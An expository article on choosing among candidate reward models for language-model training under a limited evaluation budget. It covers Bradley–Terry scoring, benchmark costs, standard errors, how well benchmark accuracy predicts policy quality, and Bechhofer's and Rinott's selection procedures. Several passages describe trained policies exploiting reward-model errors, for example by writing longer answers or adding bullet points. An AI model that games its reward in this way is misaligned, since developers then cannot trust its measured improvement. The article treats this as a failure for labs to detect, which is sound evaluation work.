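# Choosing among candidate reward models under a limited evaluation budget

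## Reward models, how they are tested, and why the tests are scarce

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number estimating how good the response is. Developers of large language models use reward models to judge qualities they cannot define with a rule, such as whether an explanation is clear or a refusal tactful. People can usually say which of two answers they prefer, and a reward model generalises from many such comparisons to answers that nobody has compared. The practice developed alongside reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method that ChatGPT made widely known. In RLHF, developers use the reward model's score to train another language model, called the policy, so faults in the score tend to carry over into the policy's behaviour.

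A lab usually has several reward models to choose from, because it can download them or train them from different starting points and datasets. It has to choose using tests that cost money and give noisy results.

### From comparisons to a score

Every reward model starts from an existing language model, called the base model. Developers usually add a small linear layer that converts the base model's internal state at the end of a response into one number, then train the resulting model on preference pairs (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Each pair consists of a prompt, a response that an annotator chose and one that the annotator rejected.

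The training rule comes from a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns each response a positive strength p, and the probability that a judge prefers response i to response j is

P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j).

Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, p = e^r, and dividing top and bottom by e^(r_i) gives

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)) = σ(r_i − r_j),

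where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one unit corresponds to a 73% chance of winning, a lead of two units to 88%.

Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. For one pair of responses, the loss is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). The loss is 0.31 if the chosen response leads by one unit. It rises to 1.31 if the chosen response trails by one unit, which produces a larger correction to the model's weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

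The Bradley–Terry formula relies on strong assumptions, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists: preferences are transitive, they depend on a single score for each response, only the difference between two scores matters, and comparisons are independent of one another and of who judged them. Real annotators often violate these assumptions, but developers use the formula because it works tolerably well.

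Adding the same constant to every score leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) note in *RewardBench 2*, the paper behind a widely used benchmark of the same name, that score ranges can differ too much for raw rewards from two reward models to be comparable. A lab therefore cannot identify the best candidate by comparing average scores. It has to check whether each candidate ranks responses correctly, or look at the results of using its scores.

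Other designs include outcome reward models, which estimate the probability that a solution is correct, and process reward models, which grade each step of a chain of reasoning. The statistics of choosing among candidates change little with the design, as long as every test yields a pass, a fail or a numerical score.

### What the scores are for

The simpler use is best-of-N sampling. The policy generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The policy's weights do not change, and a mistake by the reward model results in one bad answer.

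In reinforcement learning, the score changes the policy itself. The policy generates responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Most recipes subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The cycle repeats over many batches. If the reward model gives undeserved credit for length, for example, each round of training makes the policy's answers a little longer.

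A milder version of the same problem appears in best-of-N sampling. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, found that on one coding benchmark many reward models picked worse responses as the number of samples grew. A larger sample is more likely to contain a correct program, but also a wrong one that the reward model scores highly.

### Tests in order of cost

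Benchmark items use less of the evaluation budget than any other test. An item is a prompt with responses whose correct order is already known, and a candidate passes if it gives the best response the highest score. The share of items passed is called ranking accuracy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) identifies it as the primary metric for reward models in RLHF, mainly because it requires only preference labels and no direct access to a response's true quality. Guessing gives an accuracy of 50% when items have two responses, and 25% in most domains of RewardBench 2, where items have one correct response and three wrong ones.

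Testing a reward model takes little computing. Malik and colleagues report about 8 minutes for a model with 8 billion parameters, and around 30 GPU-hours for all 160 models they tested. Good test items are harder to get. They began with some 3,000 prompts and kept 1,865 after checking, of which only 183 test mathematics and 160 test whether a model follows precise instructions. A lab that wants more items, or items that resemble its own users' requests, has to make them. How well accuracy on such items predicts the quality of a trained policy depends partly on how the lab trains it.

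Making new items usually means paying people. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one human preference sample costs about $1.30 in labour alone, based on the crowdworker bill for an earlier dataset. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which documents a family of open reward models, gives a lower range of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. Its team of fewer than 20 trained annotators spent between 10 seconds and 5 minutes on each pair and produced about 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. Time can be a tighter constraint than money. According to Lambert, labs have to book annotators for mathematics or programming weeks ahead. Replacing the annotator with a language model can be far cheaper. Banerjee and colleagues generated and labelled synthetic pairs for one to two cents each.

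Human labels are also noisy. When two annotators in that study judged the same 50 comparisons per task, they agreed on 80% for helpfulness but only 60% for summaries. Suppose that every comparison has a right answer and that each annotator misses it independently with probability e. Two annotators then agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², so 80% agreement corresponds to an error rate of about 11%, and 60% to about 28%. Wrong labels turn some of a candidate's passes into fails and some of its fails into passes. If the errors are random, they multiply the difference between any two candidates by 1 − 2e, which is 0.77 for helpfulness and 0.45 for summaries. A real advantage of two points would appear as 1.5 points for helpfulness and 0.9 for summaries, and the lab would need roughly twice and six times as many items, respectively, to detect it. These estimates are rough, because fifty comparisons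 are few and many questions of taste have no right answer.

A best-of-N trial comes closer to actual use. The lab samples N responses to each prompt and grades the response that each candidate scores highest. Frick and colleagues built such a test from 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each; Malik and colleagues ran 113 reward models on sets of 16 responses. Both used mainly tasks where a program can check the answer. With an answer key, such a trial may cost less than a batch of human labels, but for open-ended requests it costs more. With 1,000 prompts, 16 responses each and eight candidates, the lab must generate 16,000 responses, compute 128,000 scores, and pay for up to 8,000 judgments, because the candidates' top-scoring responses will often differ.

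The test that matters most is full training, in which a lab trains one policy with each candidate reward model and compares the policies. Hardly anyone can afford to repeat it. Frick and colleagues call it "prohibitively expensive" and tested only nine reward models this way because of the cost. They used each one to build training data for the same 8-billion-parameter language model, then put the resulting policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between anonymous answers. After six days and 12,190 votes, the site rated the best three policies at 1216, 1209 and 1204, each uncertain by about ten points either way, so the experiment did not settle which of the three reward models was best.

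Reinforcement learning takes even more compute. Malik and colleagues trained 17 policies with proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm. Each run used 16 GPUs for two days, or 768 GPU-hours, about 25 times what it took to run the benchmark on all 160 models. Larger policies need far more. Lambert cites a reinforcement-learning run on a 32-billion-parameter model that used 224 GPUs for 21 days, although its rewards came from checkable answers. One run per candidate may not be enough, since the outcome varies with the random seed and the learning rate.

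The finished policy must then also be tested, which can be expensive if it is meant to act as an agent that carries out tasks with tools over many steps. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) cites costs of up to $2,829 for a single evaluation on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, and roughly $40,000 for a comparison of nine models on nine agent benchmarks.

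### True scores, measured scores and the standard error

A candidate's true score is the average it would get over unlimited items from the same source. Its measured score is its average over the items the lab ran. A candidate's gap is the highest true score among the candidates minus its own true score. If the source contains wrong labels, their effect is part of the true score, so running more items does not remove it.

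Tolochinsky and colleagues define their target slightly differently, as the average over all the examples in one fixed benchmark. A lab can learn that number exactly by running every example. But a lab that cares about the prompts its users will send next month should treat the benchmark as a sample, so some uncertainty remains even after it has run every example.

The standard error expresses how far a measured score typically lies from the true one. On a single pass-or-fail item, a candidate with true accuracy p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). At 75% accuracy this is √(0.75 × 0.25), or about 0.43. The average over n independent items has a standard error of

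√(p(1 − p) / n),

so 1,000 items give 0.43 / √1,000, about 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points. Roughly two times in three the measured score will fall within 1.4 points of the true score, and about 95% of the time within 2.7 points. Because n stands under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many items.

The formula requires the items to be independent, but they often are not. Frick and colleagues, for instance, drew five pairs of responses from each prompt in one of their tests. A candidate that gets one pair wrong because of something in the prompt is likely to get others from that prompt wrong too, so 500 pairs from 100 prompts carry less information than 500 pairs from 500 prompts.

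An error of 1.4 points matters because good candidates tend to have similar scores. In Malik and colleagues' table of leading models, those in eighth to fifteenth place all scored between 75.3% and 76.7%. With 1,865 prompts spread unevenly over six domains, the standard error of such a score is about one point, so the order within that group is close to random.

### An example with eight candidates

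In an invented example, a lab has eight candidate reward models, A to H, and can pay for 8,000 judged items. On each item, a candidate picks a response and a judge marks the pick right or wrong. The lab does not know the true accuracies in the table. The last column shows the standard error if the lab gives each candidate 1,000 items.

| Candidate | True accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Standard error at 1,000 items (points) |
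|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 | 0 | 1.35 |
| B | 75 | 1 | 1.37 |
| C | 74 | 2 | 1.39 |
| D | 72 | 4 | 1.42 |
| E | 70 | 6 | 1.45 |
| F | 68 | 8 | 1.48 |
| G | 65 | 11 | 1.51 |
| H | 60 | 16 | 1.55 |

At $1.30 each, the judgments would cost $10,400, and a team working at the pace of the Skywork annotators would need about three to four weeks.

The example uses each judgment for only one candidate and gives each candidate its own items, so the errors are independent. That suits tests in which a judge has to look at each candidate's own pick. Ready-made preference pairs require fewer labels, because one label serves all eight candidates. With 8,000 labelled pairs, each standard error would fall to about half a point. The precision of comparisons between candidates would usually improve by more than that, because a run of hard items lowers all the scores together.

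With 1,000 separate items for each candidate, the weak ones are easy to rule out. H will practically never outscore A. But the difference between the measured scores of A and B has a standard error of √(1.35² + 1.37²), or 1.9 points, almost twice the actual gap between them. B will outscore A about 30% of the time, and C will outscore A about 15% of the time. Reducing the standard error of the difference between A and B to half a point would take nearly 15,000 items for each, together more than three times the entire budget.

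The lab wants to know which candidate to pick and how good that candidate is. Picking depends only on the order of the candidates, so a lenient judge who adds three points to every score does not change the choice, but makes any estimate of quality three points too high. The two goals also require different tests. To choose well, the lab should concentrate its tests on A, B and C, but to describe the winner it needs to test only the winner. Tolochinsky and colleagues make the same distinction. They try to maximise the probability of returning the best model within a fixed number of calls, whereas an earlier method, FAQ, estimates the accuracy of a single model.

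Suppose that B happens to measure 76.8%, A measures 75.9%, and every other candidate measures lower. The lab picks B and loses one point of true accuracy, which it may not mind. If it then reports 76.8% as B's accuracy, it overstates the true figure by 1.8 points. Choosing the candidate with the highest measured score makes such overstatement more likely.

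## Choosing what to measure: which scores predict a well-trained policy

A statistical selection procedure is used to find the candidate with the highest true score, whatever that score measures. If the score has little to do with how well the trained policy performs, testing more items only makes the lab more confident in what may be the wrong candidate. The lab therefore has to decide what to measure before deciding how many items to test.

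*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reported a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the resulting policy's performance, and found that reward models with similar accuracy could produce different policies. Frick and colleagues (2024) designed their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, to predict the results of training. They trained their policies with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of labelled pairs. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this limits the analysis to static data, whereas in reinforcement learning the responses change as the policy does.

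### What RewardBench 2 measures

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 to predict both best-of-N results and the results of reinforcement learning. Its 1,865 prompts fall into six domains.

| Domain | Prompts | What makes a response right |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | 495 | It answers the question asked, not a slightly different one |
| Factuality | 475 | It contains no factual errors |
| Safety | 450 | It refuses or complies as a written rubric requires |
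| Mathematics | 183 | It reaches the correct answer |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It obeys a checkable instruction, such as avoiding the letter u |
| Ties | 102 | It is one of several correct answers, such as any colour of the rainbow |

Every domain except Ties uses items with one correct response among four. In Ties, a reward model earns credit for scoring every correct answer above every wrong one. It earns more if the margin between correct and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the correct ones. If "red" and "green" are both correct, a reward model that scored "red" far above "green" would push a policy towards always answering "red".

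The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores, so each Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as each Focus prompt. Some labs may not want this weighting.

About 70% of the prompts are previously unused requests from real users, and Malik and colleagues checked the whole set for overlap with 20 common evaluations. Many earlier benchmarks reused prompts from the tests that developers later use to grade policies, which can make a benchmark look more predictive than it is. The responses come from 20 models as well as human writers. Reward models tend to rank text from their own base model slightly higher, so a narrow pool of responses would favour some candidates.

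### Best-of-N and reinforcement learning give different answers

Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to each prompt. The responses came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model, on seven benchmarks of mathematics, coding, factual recall and other skills. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their picks, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. RewardBench 2's factuality domain was the best single predictor. Its mathematics domain was especially informative about mathematics and coding, so a lab with a narrow use in mind can learn more from one domain than from the average.

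Seventeen training runs then started from the same Tulu model, each using proximal policy optimisation (PPO) with a different reward model. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The table groups the runs by how each reward model was related to the policy.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 score | Policy score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu base model, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
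| The same, but deliberately bad | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu base model, different prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct base model | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Among the nine ordinary Tulu-based reward models, benchmark scores differ by almost 19 points and policy scores by only 1.2. The highest policy score, 60.7, came from a reward model with a benchmark score of 55.5. Policy scores level off once the benchmark score reaches about 50, so a lab would have gained nothing by using its evaluation budget to distinguish a reward model that scores 60 from one that scores 68.

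Across all 17 runs, the correlation between benchmark score and policy score is 0.72, but most of it comes from a single reward model trained on flipped preferences. That model scored 6.1 on the benchmark, and the policy trained with it scored only 38.0. Without that run, the correlation is 0.21. A lab can use the benchmark to identify terrible reward models, but the score is little help in choosing among decent ones.

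The three Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and made the best picks in the best-of-16 trial, yet they produced some of the weakest policies. The top scorer raised its policy from 54.1 to only 54.5. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the reward model and the policy having started from different models. Those starting models differed little, since Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were both trained from the Llama 3.1 base and differ only in their later training. The two reward models trained only on preference data with other prompts lost less. Malik and colleagues reran the mismatched reward models with a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting policy, and the gap remained.

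Three reward models and one policy are weak evidence for a general rule about lineage, and the experiment does not show what causes the loss. But the loss is several times the spread among the nine well-matched reward models, so a lab should not ignore it. Another accuracy benchmark would not have predicted the loss, because across the 17 reward models, scores on the three other benchmarks Malik and colleagues tried correlated with RewardBench 2 at between 0.89 and 0.97. A best-of-N trial on the policy's own responses would not have predicted it either, because the 16 responses already came from the model that PPO then trained.

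### Why an accurate reward model can train a policy slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a theoretical explanation for part of this gap. Accuracy depends only on the order in which a reward model ranks responses, while reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart their scores are.

In the simplest kind of policy, each response y has its own adjustable number, called a logit, which determines its probability π(y). Leaving aside the drift penalty, training changes that logit at the rate

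π(y) × (r(y) − r̄),

where r(y) is the response's reward and r̄ is the policy's average reward on the prompt. Suppose a policy gives either of two responses with equal probability. One reward model scores the better response 0.51 and the worse one 0.49, so the better response's logit rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. Another scores them 1 and 0, and the rate is 0.25. Both rank the responses correctly, but training starts 50 times faster with the wider scores.

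Razin and colleagues measure this separation by the reward variance, the average of (r(y) − r̄)² over the policy's own responses to a prompt. In the example the variances are 0.0001 and 0.25. Multiplying all the scores by a constant would raise the variance without adding any information, so Razin and colleagues first put all reward models on the same scale. The variances can still differ greatly, because a reward model can use most of its range on responses that the policy almost never gives and score the ones it does give nearly the same.

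Their main theorem sets a minimum training time. If V is the reward variance for the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

V^(−1/3).

Cutting V by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum tenfold. The bound applies to the true quality of the responses as well as to the reward model's score. Earlier work had shown that low variance makes the gradient, the signal that training follows, very small. Razin and colleagues add that low variance also keeps the gradient from growing quickly.

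Accuracy alone therefore guarantees little. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that improves the policy arbitrarily slowly. There is also one that ranks almost every pair of responses wrongly but improves the policy quickly, because it gives one good response a much higher score than all the others. These extreme cases are proved for simplified policies and exact gradients, and they do not mean that accurate reward models are worse. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy well and others train it badly.

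The best reward model also depends on the policy being trained. Suppose a prompt has two excellent answers, X and Y, and one reward model gives a high score only to X while another gives a high score only to Y. A policy that sometimes produces X but almost never Y will learn quickly from the first reward model and hardly at all from the second. The reverse is true for a policy that sometimes produces Y but almost never X, so no single leaderboard can rank the reward models correctly for both policies. Best-of-N sampling avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

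To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained five reward models for Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, varying the share of training pairs that came from the policy's own responses. When all the pairs came from the policy, the reward model's scores had a variance of 0.63, and it correctly ranked 66% of the policy's pairs and 63% of other models' pairs. When none did, the variance was 0.31 and the accuracies were 59% and 76%. A sixth reward model ranked every pair correctly but gave scores that were close together, with a variance of 0.11.

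After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The negative correlation partly reflects the choice of reward models, since one of the six was built to be accurate but slow to improve the policy. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. In the first couple of passes, one of the imperfect reward models improved the policy more than the true reward did. This advantage faded with longer training, and true quality could fall as the policy exploited the reward model's mistakes.

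High variance is dangerous when the reward model is inaccurate. Razin and colleagues also trained several policies with four public reward models and found that the best reward model differed from policy to policy. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score had the highest variance for every policy. Policies trained with it showed the largest rise in its reward, but this did not lead to better true quality. The experiments measured true quality with another reward model, ArmoRM, and used small policies, so the exact figures may not transfer to a large policy judged by people.

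Some ranking mistakes matter more than others, which also weakens accuracy as a predictor. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* shows that a policy can get stuck on mediocre responses if it produces them much more often than excellent ones. A reward model that wrongly scores the mediocre responses low can then speed up learning. Mistakes about responses the policy almost never produces have almost no effect.

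The paper therefore proposes a modified accuracy that does not penalize a wrong ranking when all the rejected responses score below the policy's average reward. It tests this measure with 13 reward models on four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters, with three runs for each pairing. The modified accuracy usually predicted the improvement better than ordinary accuracy, but no version had a correlation above 0.4, and some correlations were negative.

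### Checking the reasons, and matching the content

Generative reward models write an assessment of two responses before giving a verdict. Lai and colleagues found that many correct verdicts rest on bad reasons. In their example, a user says a presentation went terribly, and the reward model rightly prefers the kinder of two replies, but only because that reply has bullet points. A policy trained on such verdicts may learn to write more bullet points.

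To detect correct verdicts reached for unsound reasons, Lai and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each item and judge whether the reward model's reasons matched it. Their fidelity score is the share of items with both a correct verdict and matching reasons. Two reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, were within a point of each other in accuracy on three benchmarks. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. When the same 8-billion-parameter policy was trained with each, the reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

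Across their seven reward models, the correlation with the policies' average performance was only 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy, depending on the benchmark, and 0.92 to 0.96 for the fidelity score. That is a small sample, and RRM-32B accounts for much of the difference. When the correlations are recalculated from the published results without it, they are 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity. Lai and colleagues trained two of the remaining six models specifically to give better reasons. The fidelity score is a promising way to catch a reward model like RRM-32B, but there is only weak evidence that it ranks ordinary candidates much better than accuracy does. The score also cannot be used on a reward model that returns only a number.

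Another approach tries to match the benchmark's content to the intended use. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built *Personalized RewardBench* from 2,830 pairs of generally good responses, where only one response in each pair meets a particular user's needs. They tested six reward models in best-of-16 sampling and PPO with a policy of half a billion parameters. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and results was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Both figures are low, though higher than the 0.03 to 0.14 for two earlier personalised benchmarks. The least accurate reward model came second with both methods.

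Ma and colleagues call their rankings statistically robust because each accuracy is known to within about three points. That margin accounts for the choice of items but not for having only six reward models. With six, unrelated rankings would produce a correlation of 0.37 or more in either direction about half the time. Their best-of-16 and PPO rankings agreed except that fourth and fifth place were swapped. A best-of-N trial therefore predicted training far better here than accuracy did, although it had not done so for Malik and colleagues' Llama-based reward models.

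*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) reports the most encouraging result for accuracy in reinforcement learning. It introduces CARE, a benchmark of cultural awareness, and trains the same Tulu policy with 17 reward models built on various base models. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a general multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' ratings, while accuracy on CARE explained more than 60%, a correlation of at least 0.77. Because both comparisons used the same reward models and policies, the difference must lie in the benchmarks. Accuracy therefore seems able to predict the results of training if the benchmark's items resemble the policy's tasks.

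### How uncertain the correlations are

A correlation across reward models has its own sampling error, and its sample size is the number of reward models, no matter how many items each one answered. The usual approximation converts the correlation r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3) for n reward models. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below z to 1.96 above it, with both endpoints converted back to correlations.

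| Study | Score and use | Reward models | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Accuracy, best-of-16 | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Malik and colleagues | Accuracy, PPO, worst model left out | 16 | 0.21 | −0.32 to 0.64 |
| Razin and colleagues | Reward variance, reinforcement learning | 6 | 0.83 | 0.07 to 0.98 |
| Lai and colleagues | Accuracy on HelpSteer3, reinforcement learning | 7 | 0.37 | −0.53 to 0.88 |
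| Lai and colleagues | Fidelity on HelpSteer3, reinforcement learning | 7 | 0.95 | 0.68 to 0.99 |
| Ma and colleagues | Accuracy, PPO (rank correlation) | 6 | 0.37 | −0.63 to 0.91 |

The intervals are rough and probably too narrow, because they treat the reward models as independent draws from one population, while many in these studies share a base model or training data. With six or seven reward models, a single unusual one can determine the result, as RRM-32B nearly did. Only the best-of-16 figure is precise enough to rely on.

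Even 0.87 promises less to a lab than it seems to. Malik and colleagues' 113 reward models ranged from poor to excellent, whereas a lab's shortlist usually contains similar candidates. If the relationship is a straight line with constant scatter, and the shortlist has a fraction u of the full group's spread in benchmark scores, the correlation within the shortlist is

r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

A correlation of 0.87 falls to about 0.5 when the spread of scores is a third as large. A benchmark that ranks 113 reward models well may therefore be a mediocre guide to choosing among the top three.

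### Choosing the score in practice

The choice of score depends first on how the lab will use the reward model. For best-of-N sampling, ranking accuracy is a reasonable score, but a best-of-N trial with the lab's own policy and N is better. For reinforcement learning, the lab should use accuracy to discard poor candidates, but not to rank the good ones. It should also be wary of any candidate whose lineage or training prompts differ from the policy's. Malik and colleagues advise repeating a high-scoring reward model's recipe on a suitable base model instead of downloading the finished model. If several candidates still look good, short training runs are the most direct way to distinguish them.

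The evaluation items should contain responses from the policy the lab wants to improve. For reinforcement learning, the prompts should come from the training set, and for best-of-N sampling, from the requests users are likely to send. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, some reward models were accurate on other models' responses but not on the policy's own. Policies trained with these reward models performed poorly and tended to exploit the reward models' errors.

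The lab can measure reward variance from the same responses with little extra work. Scoring eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts with eight candidates takes 64,000 scores but no new labels. Before comparing variances, the lab should rescale each candidate's scores to a common spread on a fixed set of reference responses. The evidence covers few reward models, so a very low variance is a reason to investigate a candidate, but small differences should not decide the choice.

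Next, the lab should set the weight of each domain before it sees any results. Otherwise it may be tempted to pick weights that favour a candidate it already likes. In the example with eight candidates, suppose the 8,000 items cover three domains and the lab weights factuality at 50%, instruction following at 30% and safety at 20%. The true accuracies of the top three candidates might then break down as follows.

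| Candidate | Factuality (%) | Instructions (%) | Safety (%) | Score with weights 50/30/20 | Score with weights 30/50/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 90 | 76.0 | 72.0 |
| B | 74 | 70 | 85 | 75.0 | 74.2 |
| C | 76 | 60 | 90 | 74.0 | 70.8 |

With the lab's weights, A is the best candidate by one point. Swapping the weights of factuality and instruction following puts B ahead by more than two points. Testing on more items can't show which weights are right, because that depends on what the lab wants the policy to do.

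Averaging works badly for safety requirements because a high factuality score can make up for a low safety score. In Malik and colleagues' results, one reward model scored 76.1 overall and 88.4 on safety, while another scored 75.3 overall and 96.9 on safety. A lab that looked only at the average would slightly prefer the first, which fails more than three times as many safety items. It is better to set a minimum safety score, reject every candidate below it, and compare the rest on the weighted score.

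To check whether a reward model meets a minimum score in one category, the lab needs enough test items from that category. Suppose the lab requires 80% on safety and B scores 85% on 200 safety items. The standard error is 2.5 points, and the one-sided 95% lower limit is 85 − 1.645 × 2.5, or about 81%, so B passes. The same score on 100 items would give a lower limit of 79%, and the lab could not yet say that B meets the requirement. The trained policy also needs its own safety test, because a reward model that ranks most safety items correctly can still have a gap that the policy learns to exploit during training.

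### Signs that the score is the wrong one

The clearest sign appears during training, when the reward keeps rising but the policy's quality, as measured by separate tests or human judges, stops improving or falls. Lambert calls this over-optimisation, and Lai and colleagues saw it with RRM-32B. A lab can detect it only by periodically grading the policy with something other than the reward model.

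Responses that grow steadily longer are another warning sign. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes a family of reasoning models, compared reward models of different sizes and found that a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter one, response length stayed much more stable, and the policy did better on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests, even after a correction for style. The paper concluded that such weaknesses mattered more than benchmark scores.

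Other signs appear before any training. A candidate may do well on the benchmark's responses but badly on the policy's own, or a generative candidate may give correct verdicts for irrelevant reasons. All the candidates may also score within a few points of each other. Lai and colleagues' seven reward models were all between 72% and 77% accurate on HelpSteer3, but the policies trained with them ranged from collapsing to gaining almost eight points.

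If the lab has the budget for a few short training runs, it can check the score directly by training policies on candidates whose scores are far apart. With three candidates, policies that rank in the predicted order are only weak evidence for the score, because this would happen by chance one time in six. If the lowest-scoring candidate produces by far the best policy in repeated runs, the lab has good reason to change the score before paying for more items.

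## Setting the smallest difference that matters: indifference-zone selection

After choosing a score, a lab has to decide how many items to run, which depends on the smallest difference it wants to detect. In the example with eight candidates, A is one point better than B, and telling them apart reliably would take several times the budget. If one point of accuracy makes no practical difference, the lab can save the money by deciding in advance to accept B.

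The statistician Robert Bechhofer built a selection method on this idea in 1954. Researchers comparing crops or drugs usually tested whether all the averages were equal, which could show that the options differed but not which one to choose. Bechhofer worked out how many observations an experimenter needs to rank the options correctly with a stated probability. His work helped start the field of ranking and selection. *Review on ranking and selection* (Hong, Fan and Luo, 2021) traces the field from farm and clinical trials to computer simulation.

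### Bechhofer's sample size

The lab chooses an indifference zone, δ, which is the smallest difference in true score that matters to it, and an error probability, α, which is the highest chance of a wrong selection it will accept. Bechhofer's procedure runs the same number of items, n, on every candidate and picks the one with the highest measured score. If the best candidate is at least δ better than every other, the procedure is guaranteed to pick it with probability at least 1 − α. Without δ, no fixed n would be enough for this guarantee, because the two best candidates could be arbitrarily close.

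Goldsman, Kim and Nelson (2005), in *Statistical Selection of the Best System*, derive n in a few steps. Suppose each candidate has its own n independent items, and a single item has standard deviation σ. The difference between a rival's measured score and the best candidate's then has a standard error of σ√(2/n). On average the rival trails by its gap, so it comes out ahead only if chance favours it by more than that gap. Let Z be the amount by which chance favours the rival, measured in standard errors. The best candidate wins if, for every rival,

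Z < gap / (σ√(2/n)).

Every gap is at least δ, so it is enough that every Z is below δ / (σ√(2/n)).

With eight candidates there are seven Zs. Each is approximately a standard normal variable, but they are not independent, because an unlucky run for the best candidate helps all seven rivals at once. Half the variance of each difference comes from the best candidate's score, so any two Zs have a correlation of 1/2. The constant h is the value that the largest of the seven stays below with probability 1 − α. Setting δ / (σ√(2/n)) equal to h and solving for n gives

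n = 2h²σ² / δ².

The constant depends only on α and the number of candidates. At α = 5%, it is 1.645 for two candidates and 2.34 for eight. Schneider's *cMaxCorrNor* documents a function in the statistical language R that computes it. For eight candidates, the call is cMaxCorrNor(0.05, 7, 0.5), where 7 is the number of rivals.

At 75% accuracy, σ² is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. For δ = 2 points, n is 2 × 2.34² × 0.1875 / 0.02², or about 5,100 items per candidate. The table repeats the calculation for other values of δ, with costs at $1.30 per judgment.

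| δ (points) | Items per candidate | Items in all | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,500 | 164,000 | $214,000 |
| 2 | 5,100 | 41,000 | $53,000 |
| 3 | 2,300 | 18,300 | $24,000 |
| 4.5 | 1,000 | 8,100 | $10,500 |

The lab's 8,000 items are therefore enough only for a δ of about 4.5 points or more. Relaxing α to 10% would lower h to about 2.03 and reduce the number of items needed by a quarter. Halving δ quadruples that number, so the choice of δ matters far more than the choice of α. A lab that doesn't know how accurate its candidates are can use σ² = 0.25, the largest possible value for pass-or-fail items, which raises the number needed for δ = 2 to about 6,800 per candidate.

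These numbers assume the worst case, in which the other seven candidates are all exactly δ less accurate than the best. Bechhofer called this the least favourable configuration. The accuracies in the example are more spread out, so if the lab tested each candidate on 1,000 items, it would pick A about 64% of the time and one of A, B and C about 99% of the time. But the lab doesn't know the true accuracies, so it can't guarantee these rates in advance.

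### Rinott's two stages

Bechhofer's formula requires a known σ that is the same for all candidates. Pass-or-fail items nearly meet this requirement, but grades on a ten-point scale and the results of training runs do not. Yosef Rinott's 1978 procedure instead starts by estimating each candidate's variance.

1. Run a first batch of n₀ items on each candidate and calculate the sample variance S² of its results.
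2. Set each candidate's total number of items to h_R²S²/δ², rounded up, or to n₀ if that is larger.
3. Run the remaining items and pick the candidate with the highest average over both batches.

The constant h_R replaces √2 × h. It is larger because it also allows for errors in the estimated variances, and it grows as the first batch gets smaller. Statisticians have published tables of it. A lab should check which α a table or program assumes, because Goldsman and colleagues use α/2 in a version that reserves the other half for a screening step.

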